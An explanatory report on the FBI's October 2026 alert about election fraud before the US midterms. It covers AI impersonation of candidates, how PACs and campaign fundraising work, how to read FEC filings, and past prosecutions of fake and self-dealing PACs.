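# The FBI's October 2026 warning on AI impersonation and election scams before the US midterms

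## What does a reader need to know about US campaign money and online fraud?

On 15 October 2026 the FBI, the lead US federal agency for investigating crime, published a short alert, *Scammers Exploit 2026 U.S. Midterm Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes*. The agency warned that criminals could use the coming elections to steal money and personal data, and that artificial intelligence makes their imitations of candidates harder to spot. To understand the alert, readers need to know how American campaigns ask for money, what a PAC is and where to look one up.

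Midterm elections come halfway through a president's four-year term. On 3 November 2026 voters filled all 435 seats in the House of Representatives, 35 of the 100 in the Senate and 39 governorships. Democrats took both chambers of Congress from President Trump's Republicans, according to *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory* (St. George, 2026). For fraud, the number of people asking for money matters more than who won. USAFacts counted 2,645 congressional candidates in *How much money are candidates raising for the 2026 midterm?* By early November the Democrats among them had raised $2.1 billion and the Republicans $1.3 billion. Candidates also ask for money outside their own constituencies. A Minnesotan may get emails from campaigns in Texas, California or Florida, according to MPR News' *‘Action required,’ ‘Leadership chose, YOU’* (2026), so it is quite normal to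 receive an appeal from a politician one has never heard of.

### How campaigns raise small donations

Campaigns and parties raise grassroots money, meaning many small gifts from ordinary supporters, largely through email, text messages and online advertisements, the channels CBS News listed when it reported the Democratic National Committee's small-donor totals. Campaigns still use phone calls, but texting has replaced some of them. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, said in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) that the market expanded greatly in 2020. Landlines were disappearing, people had become wary of strangers at the door, and social media platforms stood between candidates and voters, whereas a text goes straight to the phone and stays there. Justice expected every House and Senate campaign to send texts in 2026.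 He sells the service, so he has a reason to overstate demand, but campaigns also have a financial incentive to text. Erik Nesbit of Northwestern University said in Axios' *Illinois midterm robotexts and calls could help voter turnout* (2026) that mass messages are cheap enough to be worth sending even if only a few people respond. One Illinois voter told Axios that he was getting 20 to 30 texts and three to five phone calls a day.

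That voter had put his number on the National Do Not Call Registry, the federal list for people who want no sales calls. It did not help, because the FCC, the federal telecommunications regulator, exempts political calls and texts from the registry. A campaign still needs a person's prior consent before it sends a text with an autodialler (equipment that dials numbers automatically) or places a recorded call to a mobile phone. It needs no consent to send a text by hand or to make up to three recorded calls to a home landline in any 30 days. So a political text from an unknown number can be lawful even if the recipient never signed up for anything.

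A genuine campaign text can also be partly written by AI. Javaid described companies that train chatbots to sound like a candidate and hold thousands of text conversations at once. Almost always, a person writes and sends the first message, and the bot takes over when the recipient replies. Vector Political, one such company, said it had sent two and a half million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Nobody seems to know how many campaigns use these tools, since the vendors' clients prefer not to talk about it. Because some real campaigns do use them, an AI-written text in a candidate's style is not proof of fraud.

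The link in a fundraising message typically leads to a donation page. The dominant companies running these pages are ActBlue for Democrats and WinRed for Republicans. Each takes the donor's card payment and passes the money to the committee the donor chose. ActBlue reported handling $586 million in the second quarter of 2026, its best quarter outside a presidential election year. WinRed processed over $565 million in 2025, a year without federal general elections, and reported in its review of that year that it served more than 7,000 campaigns, from mayoral races to the US Senate.

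Both platforms also let donors store their payment details. On WinRed, 47% of donors in 2025 had a saved profile, and WinRed advertises that these donors can give to the next candidate in a few clicks. ActBlue's version, ActBlue Express, can be even faster. A notice on the campaign page *Rep. George Whitesides Announces Over $811,000 Raised in Third Quarter* says that if visitors have saved their details, their donation will go through as soon as they click an option. This convenience probably also accustoms donors to paying from a link in a message without checking who is asking.

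### Who receives the money, and where to look them up

A political donation goes to a committee, and the type of committee determines what the candidate gets out of it.

A candidate's authorised committee is the campaign itself. It has the candidate's permission to raise money in their name, and it spends that money on getting them elected. Federal law limits how much each donor may give it.

A political action committee, or PAC, is an organisation that raises and spends money to influence elections. The FEC's *Registering as a PAC* explains that an individual or a group can set up an ordinary PAC, meaning one that is not a party committee, a candidate's authorised committee or a fund set up by a company or trade union. (Company and union funds are often called PACs too, but they may ask only a limited group of people for money.) A traditional PAC can give money to candidates and pay for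 its own messages supporting them, according to the FEC's *Types of nonconnected PACs*. Many members of Congress also run a "leadership PAC", usually to support other candidates.

A super PAC may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions. But according to the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*, it may not give money to federal candidates or coordinate its communications with them. It can only spend independently, for instance on advertisements made without the candidate's involvement.

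Suppose someone gives $25 to support a Senate candidate. If the money goes to the candidate's own committee, the campaign can spend it. If it goes to a traditional PAC, the PAC's managers decide whether the campaign gets some of it or none. If it goes to a super PAC, the campaign cannot lawfully receive any of it, even if the super PAC supports the candidate. All three might send the donor texts showing the candidate's face. The FBI's alert blurs the distinction slightly by giving a candidate's campaign committee as an example of a PAC, while the FEC treats the two as different.

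The Federal Election Commission (FEC) keeps the register of these committees. It also enforces campaign finance law in civil cases, but the register is more useful to a donor who has received a suspicious text. A committee registers by filing a Statement of Organization (Form 1) and must then file regular financial reports. The thresholds for registering are low. A national or state party organisation, for example, must register within 10 days of raising or spending more than $1,000 in a calendar year.

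The FEC publishes these filings online, where anyone can search them for free. They show what a committee raised and spent, in enough detail that the political scientist Adam Bonica could analyse more than 300 million individual donations for an investigation in his newsletter, data4democracy. By the FEC's count, congressional candidates raised about $1.5 billion during 2025. A donor needs a committee's name to look it up. Fortune (2024) reported experts' advice to check the fine print at the bottom of the donation page, which must name the group.

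The register covers only federal races; candidates for governor or mayor file with state or local authorities. Committees report at intervals, so one formed last week may have a name and address on file but no financial reports. A committee registers by describing itself on a form, and the FBI cautions in its alert that some scam committees may appear registered.

### Where the FBI's warnings come from

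The FBI collects reports of online crime through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which has taken complaints since 2000, at first as the Internet Fraud Complaint Center. Anyone who believes an online crime has affected them may file a complaint, including people outside the United States, and a person may also file for someone else. IC3 defines online crime broadly enough to include fraudulent phone calls, because almost all calls now travel over internet technology. It receives nearly 3,000 complaints a day, according to N.C. Cooperative Extension's *FBI Marks 25 Years of Cybercrime* (2026).

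Staff at the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) analyse complaints and may refer them to federal, state, local or foreign police, who decide whether to investigate, so filing a complaint does not in itself open a case. IC3 states in its terms that it will not contact people who file complaints. Complaints also help the FBI notice patterns and tell the public about them.

It does that through public service announcements (PSAs), which are short notices on IC3's website that typically describe a type of crime, offer advice on avoiding it and explain how to report it. They have no legal force. The FBI issued three about the elections on 15 October 2026. The third was about scams, and the other two covered threats to election workers and election crimes such as vote buying.

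### The vocabulary of online fraud

Much of this fraud aims to obtain personally identifiable information (PII), which is information that identifies a particular person, such as a birth date, driving licence number or Social Security number. Phishing uses deceptive emails to trick people into giving up PII or money. Smishing, a blend of "SMS" and "phishing", does the same by text message, and vishing does it by voice call or voice message.

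A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing things they never said or did. A voice clone is synthetic speech that software builds from recordings of a particular person to sound like them. A scammer who phones voters with a clone of a senator's voice is therefore using a deepfake for vishing, or phishing by phone.

### Why a genuine appeal looks like a scam

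WBUR's *Tired of spammy political donation texts?* (2024) quotes an ordinary fundraising text from the 2024 campaign: "I CAN'T BELIEVE IT! Trump just told EVERY Catholic to join CatholicVote". The text included a link to a donation request. CatholicVote is a real advocacy group, but the message closely resembles what a scammer would write for smishing. It is excited, uses a famous candidate's name, comes from someone other than that candidate and asks for payment through a link.

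Each of these features has an innocent explanation. The text may be unsolicited because FCC rules allow some unsolicited texts. It includes a link so donors can reach the payment page, and it mentions the candidate because supporters care far more about them than about the group.

Urgency, the other standard ingredient, also sometimes has a real basis. Midwest Values PAC's *And the “Least Annoying Ask” is…* asked readers to give before an "FEC deadline TONIGHT". Such a deadline ends a period that the committee must report on. A gift made the next morning would still reach the committee but would appear in a later report. Campaigns & Elections' *Democrats Reckon With Digital Fundraising Tactics Ahead of 2026* described candidates and committees giving up warnings about deadlines that did not exist and promises of doubtful "matches", in which an unnamed person supposedly multiplies each gift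 (one text promised an "800% MATCH").

Bonica argues that these appeals use much the same psychological tactics that police and consumer groups list as signs of financial abuse of the elderly, including manufactured urgency, guilt, fear and imitation official notices. He is a critic of the industry, and lawyers for several of the organisations he studied objected to his work, including to any suggestion that their clients target older people. Whatever the senders intend, the wording is similar, and readers can check this against almost any week's inbox. Bonica also reports that ActBlue tightened its rules to forbid fundraisers on its platform from impersonating candidates or advertising donation matches they could not verify, which suggests that these practices were not limited to outright criminals.

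Journalists and election officials also mistake real voter outreach for scams. In August 2024, television stations in Detroit, Arizona and Pennsylvania warned viewers about texts that told people they were not registered to vote and offered a link, and Pennsylvania election officials put out an alert. Krebs on Security (2024) traced the messages to Movement Labs, a political consulting firm in San Francisco, whose founder said it was trying to get people registered and had chosen the wording because it worked best in tests. The websites behind the links were a few weeks old, gave little or no sign of who ran them, and in one case asked for a name, address, date of birth and phone number. Fortune reported that two months later election officials were still flagging the sender as a scam, after it wrongly told thousands of Pennsylvanians that they had already voted, an error the group blamed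 on a typo.

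## What did the FBI warn of in October 2026, and what was new?

The FBI's alert on election scams, number I-101526-3-PSA, is about 600 words long. It describes four schemes, gives six tips and explains how to report a scam. The FBI presented it as an update to *Scammers Exploit 2024 US General Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2024), an alert it issued a week before the 2024 presidential election. Most of the content, including all four schemes, was already in that alert. The main addition is a short passage on AI. The FBI also revised its advice about PACs and made its opening claim more cautious.

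### The four schemes

According to the FBI, scammers use candidates' names, images, logos and slogans to collect fake contributions, sell merchandise that never arrives or steal PII that they can use for other fraud. The agency lists four schemes:

- In a campaign investment pool, scammers promise donors a guaranteed return on their money, supposedly payable once the candidate wins. They also encourage victims to recruit other people in return for a larger share of the payout.
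- In the PAC scheme, scammers ask for donations to a legitimate PAC or campaign with which they have no connection, and keep the money.
- In the online purchase scheme, scammers take orders for political merchandise and never ship it.
- In the voter registration scheme, scammers text or email people to tell them that they are not registered to vote in their state. A link leads to a fake state registration page, which collects their PII.

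The FBI is concerned that scammers will use personal information stolen through the fake registration page for identity theft, and perhaps to target the same person again. They can do this even if the page itself takes no money.

The FBI does not mention AI in its descriptions of these schemes, and scammers could run any of them without it, using only a copied logo and a cheap website.

The FBI also calls the PAC scheme "ScamPACs", which can cause confusion. It is describing fake PACs, in which scammers pose as a real committee or invent one. Strictly, a scam PAC is a registered committee that raises money for a cause but spends nearly all of it on fundraising and its own operators. The difference matters for one of the FBI's new tips, because a scam PAC has to file financial reports with the FEC and a fake PAC files none.

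### What the FBI changed

The two alerts differ mainly in these respects:

| | 29 October 2024 | 15 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time left before election day | 7 days | 19 days |
| Opening claim | Scammers are "exploiting" the election | Scammers "could exploit" the election |
| AI | Nothing | Two sentences on AI-made voices, images and messages |
| How to check a PAC | Look up its registration | Look up its registration and its accounts; high administrative costs may be a sign of a scam |
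| How to check a caller or sender | Be cautious | Be cautious, and confirm that the contact details belong to the organisation |
| Where to report a scam | IC3 | IC3 or a local FBI field office |
| Help for older victims | A telephone hotline for people aged 60 or over | Nothing |

The change to the opening claim is easy to miss because both titles begin "Scammers Exploit", so anyone who reads only the 2026 title gets the stronger version. The FBI did not explain the new wording. It may have had fewer complaints to go on, since it published the 2026 alert 12 days earlier in the campaign than the previous one, or someone may simply have drafted the sentence more carefully. Elsewhere in the alert, the FBI still describes the schemes in the present tense. The word "could" is therefore only weak evidence that the agency had seen little election fraud by mid-October.

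The FBI's advice about PACs is more useful than it was in 2024. Back then, it told donors to check that a committee was on the FEC's register, but cautioned that some scam PACs were on it too and that "additional due diligence" might be necessary, without saying what that would involve. In the 2026 alert, the FBI tells donors to read the committee's financial filings and to be suspicious of high spending on fundraising, consulting, compliance or other administrative costs. However, it gives no figure for "high", and honest committees also spend money on fundraising.

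This tip also works only against scam PACs in the strict sense. If a scammer uses the name of a respectable PAC, as in the scheme the FBI describes, a donor who looks up that name will find a genuine registration and healthy accounts, and may well feel reassured. The other new tip, to confirm that the contact details in an unsolicited message belong to the organisation, suits this case better because it might show the donor that the PAC has never used that phone number or website.

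The 2026 alert dropped the number of the Elder Justice Hotline, which the 2024 alert had included. The hotline is a Department of Justice service that could help victims aged 60 or over file a complaint with IC3. The FBI gave no reason for leaving it out. The 2026 alert also added local field offices as a place to report scams, which may help people who struggle with an online form, although the FBI did not offer them for that purpose.

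The FBI also dropped a sentence from its account of fake registration pages. In 2024 it had noted that the victim "may or may not already be registered" with their state. This was useful to voters because it implies that such a message is no evidence of whether they are registered. Both alerts direct voters to vote.gov, the federal government's voter registration site, to check for themselves.

The remaining tips are much the same. The FBI advises people not to give PII to strangers or click unknown links, to remember that a campaign donation is not an investment, and to look up sellers on BBB.org before buying. BBB.org is the website of the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that collects complaints about companies. In the 2026 alert, the BBB.org link is faulty and points to an address on IC3's own site.

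### The passage on AI

In the two new sentences, the FBI says scammers use AI to pose as candidates, their campaigns, public bodies or a victim's "trusted contacts", with highly realistic voices, pictures and texts. It adds that this realism makes the schemes harder to detect and victims more likely to lose money or expose their personally identifiable information.

Here the FBI said that scammers already use AI in this way, including to imitate candidates, not just that they "could". But it did not link the claim to any of the four schemes or say how often this happens. Part of the passage also applies outside elections, since a "trusted contact" might be a friend or a relative. The list does not include video, which is probably what most people picture when they hear about AI fakes.

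None of the six tips is specific to AI, and the FBI doesn't explain how to recognise a synthetic voice or image. This may be deliberate, since a donor can check a phone number the same way whether the caller is a human impersonator or a computer program.

The passage on AI was new to the FBI's election scam alert, but the FBI had already warned about AI-enabled fraud elsewhere. The alert's list of related notices includes *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*, published in December 2024, five weeks after that year's election alert. The new passage therefore probably brings the election alert into line with this general warning, rather than reporting a discovery from the 2026 campaign.

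The alert contains no cases. The FBI did not name a candidate whom scammers imitated, count victims or estimate losses, either for AI or for the four schemes. Both the 2024 and 2026 alerts include the claim that such schemes have previously exploited state and local elections, but neither identifies one of those elections. The alert is therefore good evidence of what worried the FBI but very poor evidence of how common the problem was.

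The FBI may still have had cases, since it can disclose just as little about attacks that it says have happened. On 5 December it announced that hackers had been using AI against organisations in several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. It did not specify which US agencies the hackers had targeted or who was responsible, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

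### The companion alerts

The two other election alerts the FBI published on 15 October contain nothing about AI. One is a general guide to federal election crimes, which the FBI divides into ballot or voter fraud, campaign finance violations, threats to election workers, and civil rights violations such as voter intimidation.

It also covers donors, this time as possible offenders. The FBI's examples include giving more than the legal limit and "straw donor" schemes, in which someone makes a contribution in another person's name. Campaigns can also break the law by accepting foreign money or spending donations on personal expenses. Like the scam alert, it advises people to look up a committee on the FEC's website before donating.

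Another election crime is intentionally lying about the time, place or manner of an election to stop qualified people from voting. A text with a false polling date could look very similar to one with a link to a fake registration page, but the first sender wants to prevent a vote and the second wants personal information. The FBI asks people to report scams to IC3 or a field office, and suspected election crimes to a field office or its electronic tip page. A voter who isn't sure which kind of text they received can report it to a field office.

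The other companion alert covers threats to election workers. The FBI (2026) defines these workers broadly, from the senior officials who run a state's elections to volunteers at polling stations, and includes contractors and vendors. In the alert, the FBI offers no protective advice and mainly asks people to report threats, with screenshots, names, dates and locations if they have them. Little more than a week later, on 23 October, IC3 listed a new alert about suspicious letters mailed to state and local election officials, media organisations and polling companies. The letters contained white powder.

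### The joint alert on phishing

On 16 October the FBI issued another election warning, this time with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect computer systems and critical infrastructure, including election systems. It appears to be the alert IC3 lists under that date, *Cyber Threat Actors Use a Variety of Techniques to Target Election and Campaign Officials*.

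The scam alert is for voters and donors, while the joint alert is mainly for the people who run elections and campaigns. The joint alert concerns attackers seeking passwords and sensitive information. These attacks could also harm donors, because a scammer who got into a campaign's email account could send supporters a fraudulent appeal from the campaign's real address.

Two secondary accounts give more detail, though neither is a strong source. One, an unsigned EconoTimes news item titled *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026), reported that the agencies had urged election administrators, candidates, campaigns and the public to watch for phishing. It also reported that criminals could use AI to write emails and texts that seem to come from election authorities, campaigns or other trusted organisations.

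The other account is a self-published post on a site where readers can tip writers. In *Election Officials Flagged as High-Value Targets in New Federal Cyber Alert*, Mchunu (2026) wrote that AI now lets attackers write messages that sound like a native speaker's everyday language, so poor grammar and spelling are no longer reliable signs of a fake. He also reported that smishing through encrypted chat apps had risen over the past year, and that attackers were using deepfake audio and video to create false identities and make their approaches more convincing.

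The point about deepfakes comes only from Mchunu, as EconoTimes did not mention them. The two accounts also differ on how definite the threat was. EconoTimes wrote of "potential" attacks, while Mchunu wrote that attackers were "actively preparing" campaigns against officials. Neither quoted the agencies at length, so it would be unwise to rely on either one's wording.

The recommended measures, as Mchunu listed them, are for organisations and would not help an individual donor much. They include:

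- login methods that a fake website cannot defeat by collecting a password
- labels on emails that come from outside the organisation
- strong spam filters
- accounts that give each employee access only to what their job requires
- training staff to confirm unusual requests through a second channel.

### "Super intelligence"

According to EconoTimes, the joint alert attributed part of the danger to advances in "super intelligence", a term that President Trump had approved for AI. Mchunu also used it. The term usually means AI far more capable than people, but here it means any AI, including an ordinary chatbot that writes a phishing email.

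The usage comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026. The order told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" but did not change the legal definition of AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The FBI was following the order by December, when it wrote of "SI-enabled campaigns" in the alert that Skinner covered.

The FBI used the term "artificial intelligence (AI)" in its scam alert of 15 October, more than two weeks after the order. The agency may have drafted the text earlier or been slow to adopt the new term. The different wording is not evidence that the scam alert and the joint alert are about different technologies. Because of the change in terms, someone who searches federal warnings for "AI" may now miss some of them.

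### How the press reported the scam alert

The words "deepfake" and "clone" do not appear anywhere in the scam alert. Readers met them in the headlines.

*Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) appeared on the cybersecurity site Help Net Security on 16 October, and its full headline ended with "FBI warns". Markovic quoted the FBI's "could exploit" and paraphrased the AI passage accurately. The phrase "a cloned voice" comes from Max Gannon, an intelligence manager at the security company Cofense, who said that AI had removed the clumsy mistakes that used to give scams away. Anyone who read only the headline would have attributed Gannon's wording to the FBI.

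"Clone" is a fair word for a highly realistic voice that impersonates a candidate. The bigger problem is that the headline presents voice cloning as the main method of a crime wave already under way. The FBI listed voices alongside images and written messages, and did not connect the voices to any actual theft.

Three days later TechRadar published *FBI warns of torrent of scams and deepfakes* (Collins, 2026). The joint alert had come out by then, and if Mchunu's account of it is right, the word "deepfakes" may have come from there. "Torrent" is harder to justify, because it suggests a large and rising number of cases and the FBI had given no number in the scam alert.

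At least one local report made the opposite mistake and left out AI altogether. *Scammers Using Election Buzz to Target Voters, FBI Says* (2026), from the Detroit radio station WJR, covered fake donation requests, misleading texts and emails, and people posing as election organisations to collect personal and financial information, all of which the station could have reported in 2024.

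## How do fake and self-dealing PACs take donors' money?

The FBI uses one name for both fake PACs, which steal donors' money, and scam PACs, which are registered committees that spend it on fundraising and their own operators. Much of that spending can be legal.

### A donation to a fake PAC

Suppose a voter gets a text that appears to come from a PAC she has heard of. She follows the link to a page with the PAC's logo and gives $25 by card. The money goes to an account the scammer controls. The real PAC never learns that she tried to give, so it can't warn her, and the scammer files nothing with the FEC. If she had ordered a campaign hat, she would notice when it didn't arrive, but a donor expects nothing back. Not finding her name in the real PAC's filings wouldn't reveal the scam either, because a committee only has to name donors who give more than $200 in a year.

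Harold Taub, a former House candidate from Rhode Island, did something similar with committees he made up. According to the Justice Department's *Former Candidate for U.S. House of Representatives Sentenced After Conviction for Fraud*, he solicited money for Keeping America in Republican Control and a similar organisation in Ohio. He told donors that both were federally registered, that all the staff were volunteers and that "100 percent" of donations supported candidates. He had registered neither, which donors could have discovered within minutes by searching the FEC's register, and he spent most of the money on himself. He also used a former ambassador's name without permission, and carried on after being told to stop.

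Some schemes combine impersonation with a committee that has its own name and bank account. In December 2024 a grand jury charged Jason Pallante of Florida with mail and wire fraud over the America Great PAC, which he presented as a super PAC. The Justice Department's *Florida Resident Indicted for Political Fundraising Fraud* describes dozens of websites that he allegedly built to look like those of particular presidential candidates, using their photographs, their campaigns' fonts and first-person text. All the money went to his PAC, including cheques made out to the candidates. Prosecutors said that none of it supported those candidates and that Pallante paid himself about $496,000 over two years. A court would still have to test these accusations.

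### A donation to a scam PAC

A scam PAC registers with the same form as an honest committee. Its operator gives it an appealing name and hires a firm to raise money by phone, post or email, often for a share of the proceeds.

Robert Piaro of Wisconsin ran four such committees, and his indictment, the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Robert Piaro* (2023), is unusually detailed about where the money went. The largest, the US Veterans Assistance Foundation, raised over $15.4 million between 2017 and 2022. On the indictment's figures, a $25 gift to it went roughly like this:

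1. The donor took a call or opened a letter asking for money to help veterans. The PAC's publicity said that donations would help it "educate local, state, and federal leaders" about their needs.
2. About $21 went to a group of telemarketing companies that one person controlled.
3. About 50 cents went to Piaro, and another 14 cents to relatives who mainly forwarded bills to the accountants.
4. About $1 went to recognisable politics, namely advertising for three federal candidates and donations to a PAC that helped one party's House candidates.
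5. The PAC filed its accounts with the FEC, which published them.

The indictment does not account for the last couple of dollars. Piaro paid himself about $527,000 across all four committees, less than 2% of what they raised. So the treasurer of a scam PAC may not profit most from it.

According to the indictment, Piaro agreed in 2017 and 2018 that the telemarketer would advance certain PACs about $30,000 each and then keep all the money it raised for them during a set period. The callers still asked for donations in the PACs' names, but donations made during that period added nothing to the PACs' funds beyond the advance.

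Telemarketers can also deceive donors themselves. Richard Zeitlin ran a call centre business in Las Vegas that typically kept about 90% of donations and sometimes all of them. According to the Justice Department, he had staff alter the scripts so that a PAC sounded like a charity that helped people directly. When a PAC's treasurer confronted him with donors' complaints, he denied that the calls were happening and refused to hand over recordings. The Justice Department's *United States v. Richard Zeitlin* lists 20 of the PACs he worked for, including all four of Piaro's committees and others whose names few people would associate with a political organisation, such as Children's Leukemia Support Network and Autism Hear Us Now.

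In another version, the operator owns the fundraising firm. *Political Parasites* (2023), from the Office of Congresswoman Katie Porter, reprints a description by Ann Ravel, a former chair of the FEC. In her account, an urgent email with a well-known politician's photograph asks people to sign a petition and then to give a small sum. The PAC pays the money to a consulting firm owned by its treasurer, and the firm uses it to send more emails and raise more money.

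Porter's report, which argues for tougher laws, lists two features that the FEC uses to identify scam PACs. They mislead donors by spending most of the money on operating costs and little or none on the advertised cause, and they often pay large sums to vendors in which their managers have a financial interest. The term has no legal definition, and people disagree about where it applies. Porter's office applies it to the Lincoln Project, an anti-Trump group that raised $87 million and paid at least $27 million to a firm belonging to one of its founders. A consulting firm may spend much of what it receives on advertisements for its client, so the size of the payment does not show how much the founders kept.

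### How to read a committee's spending

PACs report their finances on the FEC's Form 3X. Suppose a PAC raises $1,000,000 from individuals in its first year. It pays $870,000 to fundraising vendors and $100,000 for consulting and administration, and spends the remaining $30,000 on politics, with $10,000 going to candidates and $20,000 to its own advertisements supporting them. The filing would look like this:

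| What the PAC did | Amount | Where to find it on Form 3X |
|---|---|---|
| Raised money from individuals | $1,000,000 | Line 11(a), contributions from individuals |
| Paid fundraising vendors | $870,000 | Line 21(b), operating expenditures |
| Paid for consulting and administration | $100,000 | Line 21(b), operating expenditures |
| Gave to candidates | $10,000 | Line 23, contributions to candidates and committees |
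| Bought its own advertisements | $20,000 | Line 24, independent expenditures |

A donor who gave $25 to this PAC paid $21.75 to fundraisers and $2.50 for overheads, and put 75 cents into politics.

The summary page combines fundraising and administration in a single figure of $970,000. To separate them, a reader has to open Schedule B, the itemised list of payments, which gives each payee's name and address, the amount and a short description such as "telemarketing" or "consulting". Porter's report treats a vendor with the same address as the PAC as a warning sign. But a PAC does not have to disclose whether its officers own a vendor or how much work the vendor did.

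An honest PAC could file the same figures. A new committee has no supporters yet, so it has to rent lists of names and approach many people who will never give. Suppose it pays $870,000 to find its first donors, and the next year the same people give another $1,000,000 in response to emails that cost $150,000. That leaves $850,000 for politics and overheads. A scam PAC keeps spending a high share of its money on fundraising year after year. A donor can't tell the two apart from one year's accounts, and in October there is no second year to check for a PAC that formed in the spring.

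A committee saving for advertisements in the last weeks of a campaign will have spent almost nothing on politics by the summer, though its report should show plenty of cash in hand. Committees also report some genuine political work, such as paying staff to knock on doors, as operating expenditures.

If a PAC reports no contributions to candidates, that is also weaker evidence than it used to be that the PAC is fake or self-dealing. The Center for Public Integrity examined FEC data up to June 2010 and found that more than 3,700 of the 4,200-odd PACs that had spent money over two campaign cycles had given to at least one candidate. These figures come from before super PACs became common, and super PACs are barred from giving to federal candidates.

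A bad PAC can also make its figures look better than they are. According to the indictment, three of Piaro's committees began endorsing candidates in some of their fundraising calls and letters from about 2021, then reported part of the cost, about $995,000 in total, as independent expenditures for things like phone lists and telemarketing payroll. If the PAC in the example moved $300,000 of its telemarketing bill to line 24 in this way, its apparent political spending would rise from 3% to 32–33%, although the candidates would be no better off. Schedule E, which itemises line 24, would still show the payee and purpose of each entry, so it is worth reading as well as the total.

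### The prosecutions

Federal prosecutors have won convictions against operators of both fake and self-dealing PACs, usually for mail or wire fraud. Most of the defendants had registered their committees with the FEC.

Fraudulent PAC operators often lied about specific, checkable uses of the money. Kyle Prall, a Texan who ran committees called Feel Bern, HC4President and Trump Victory, advertised that donations would pay for voters' transport to the polls and for training volunteers. The Justice Department's *Texas Man Sentenced to Prison for Fraudulent Scheme* reports that he used the committees' debit cards for expenses including a trip to Belize, bottle service and a pet-cleaning fee. Kelley Rogers, a Maryland consultant, promised lawyers and get-out-the-vote work for the 2013 elections in Virginia and paid for neither. He and others also billed his PACs for work nobody had done, according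 to the Justice Department's *Political Consultant Sentenced for Fraud Involving Scam PACs*.

James Bell copied the presidential campaigns' logos and slogans and promised that his PACs would match each gift five times over, but they matched none. The Justice Department's *Nevada Man Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison for Scams* says he sent solicitations to more than 40,000 recipients and defrauded over 2,000 people, which works out at a loss of roughly $170 each. He also told the FEC that his PACs had spent money supporting both presidential campaigns, so the filings would have misled anyone who relied on them.

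Bell had one PAC for Trump and another for Biden. uPolitics reported that Matthew Tunstall, Robert Reyes and Kyle Davies had done much the same in 2016, when their Liberty Action Group claimed to support Trump and their Progressive Priorities claimed to support Clinton. They advertised through recorded calls, radio and the internet. According to the Justice Department's *Three Individuals Sentenced for Soliciting Millions of Dollars in Contributions*, Tunstall and Reyes had a vendor withdraw about $353,000 more than the PACs owed it and pass the excess to shell companies the two men controlled. An overpayment like that could look like an ordinary bill on a PAC's filing.

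Unlike the PACs in the other cases, Christopher Richardson's super PAC had no real donors to cheat. The Justice Department's *Man Sentenced for Maintaining Fictitious Super PAC and Credit Card Fraud* (2024) describes how he invented a treasurer, several donors and $4.8 million in donations, then reported more than $1.5 million in spending against Senate candidates and finally a refund of the whole $4.8 million. He used one invented donor's name as an alias to get a credit card and made about 200 transactions with it. The super PAC was registered with the FEC even though its reports were entirely false.

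The dollar amounts and criminal sentences below come mainly from Justice Department announcements. The figures for Rogers's largest known PAC come from Porter's report, the scale of Zeitlin's fraud from ABC News' *Las Vegas man pleads guilty in lucrative telemarketing scam*, and Piaro's sentence from Bishop (2025), *PAC Treasurer Avoids Prison For $26.4M Fundraising Fraud*.

| Defendant and year of sentence | Raised | Reached candidates or causes | Sentence |
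|---|---|---|---|
| Taub, 2019 | About $1.6 million | No figure given; over $1 million went on personal expenses | 36 months in prison |
| Prall, 2019 | $548,428 | Under $5,100 | 36 months in prison |
| Rogers, 2020 | Almost $10 million, through one of his PACs | $48,400 from that PAC | 3 years in prison |
| Bell, 2021 | Over $346,000 | No figure given | 46 months in prison, partly for COVID loan fraud |
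| Tunstall, Reyes and Davies, 2023 | About $4 million | No figure given | 10 years, 7 years and 5 years' probation |
| Richardson, 2024 | Nothing; he invented $4.8 million | Nothing | 18 months in prison, partly for credit card fraud |
| Zeitlin, 2024 | Tens of millions of dollars | PACs typically received about 10% | 121 months in prison |
| Piaro, 2025 | $26.4 million (over $28 million in the indictment) | About $620,000 to politics, on the indictment's figures | 30 months' home detention |

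The size of the fraud does not reliably predict the sentence. Piaro's PACs raised almost 50 times as much as Prall's committees did, but Piaro avoided prison. He had pleaded guilty in January 2025 to one count of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Robert Piaro* (2023). Zeitlin made $8.9 million from his crime, far more than Piaro paid himself. Zeitlin also lied under oath and told employees to delete messages once he knew of the investigation. These differences may explain some of the gap between the two men's sentences.

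None of the announcements mentions AI. Most of these frauds took place before convincing voice clones were cheap and easy to make, and the operators used call scripts, copied logos and ordinary advertisements. AI might make such appeals cheaper or more persuasive, but a scam PAC doesn't need to imitate anyone's voice, because its callers can truthfully give the name of a registered committee.

Theft from a genuine PAC is a separate crime. As treasurer of the National Venture Capital Association's PAC, former lobbyist Jonas Murphy embezzled more than $1 million, which he later repaid. He received six months' home detention and five years' probation, according to NOTUS's *Former Lobbyist Who Embezzled from PAC Avoids Prison*.

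### Jack Daly's return

In 2017 the lawyers Jack Daly and Nathanael Pendley raised $1.6 million through a committee called Draft PAC, supposedly to persuade David Clarke, then a Milwaukee sheriff, to run for the Senate. Clarke said publicly that he would not run and called the PAC a scam. The two men kept asking for money and spent most of it on raising more, according to prosecutors quoted in Roll Call's *Guilty pleas in ‘scam PAC’ case tied to 2017 Wisconsin Senate race*. Both pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit mail fraud and lie to the FEC. In December 2023 a judge sentenced Daly to four months in prison, fined him $20,000 and ordered him to pay nearly $70,000 in restitution.

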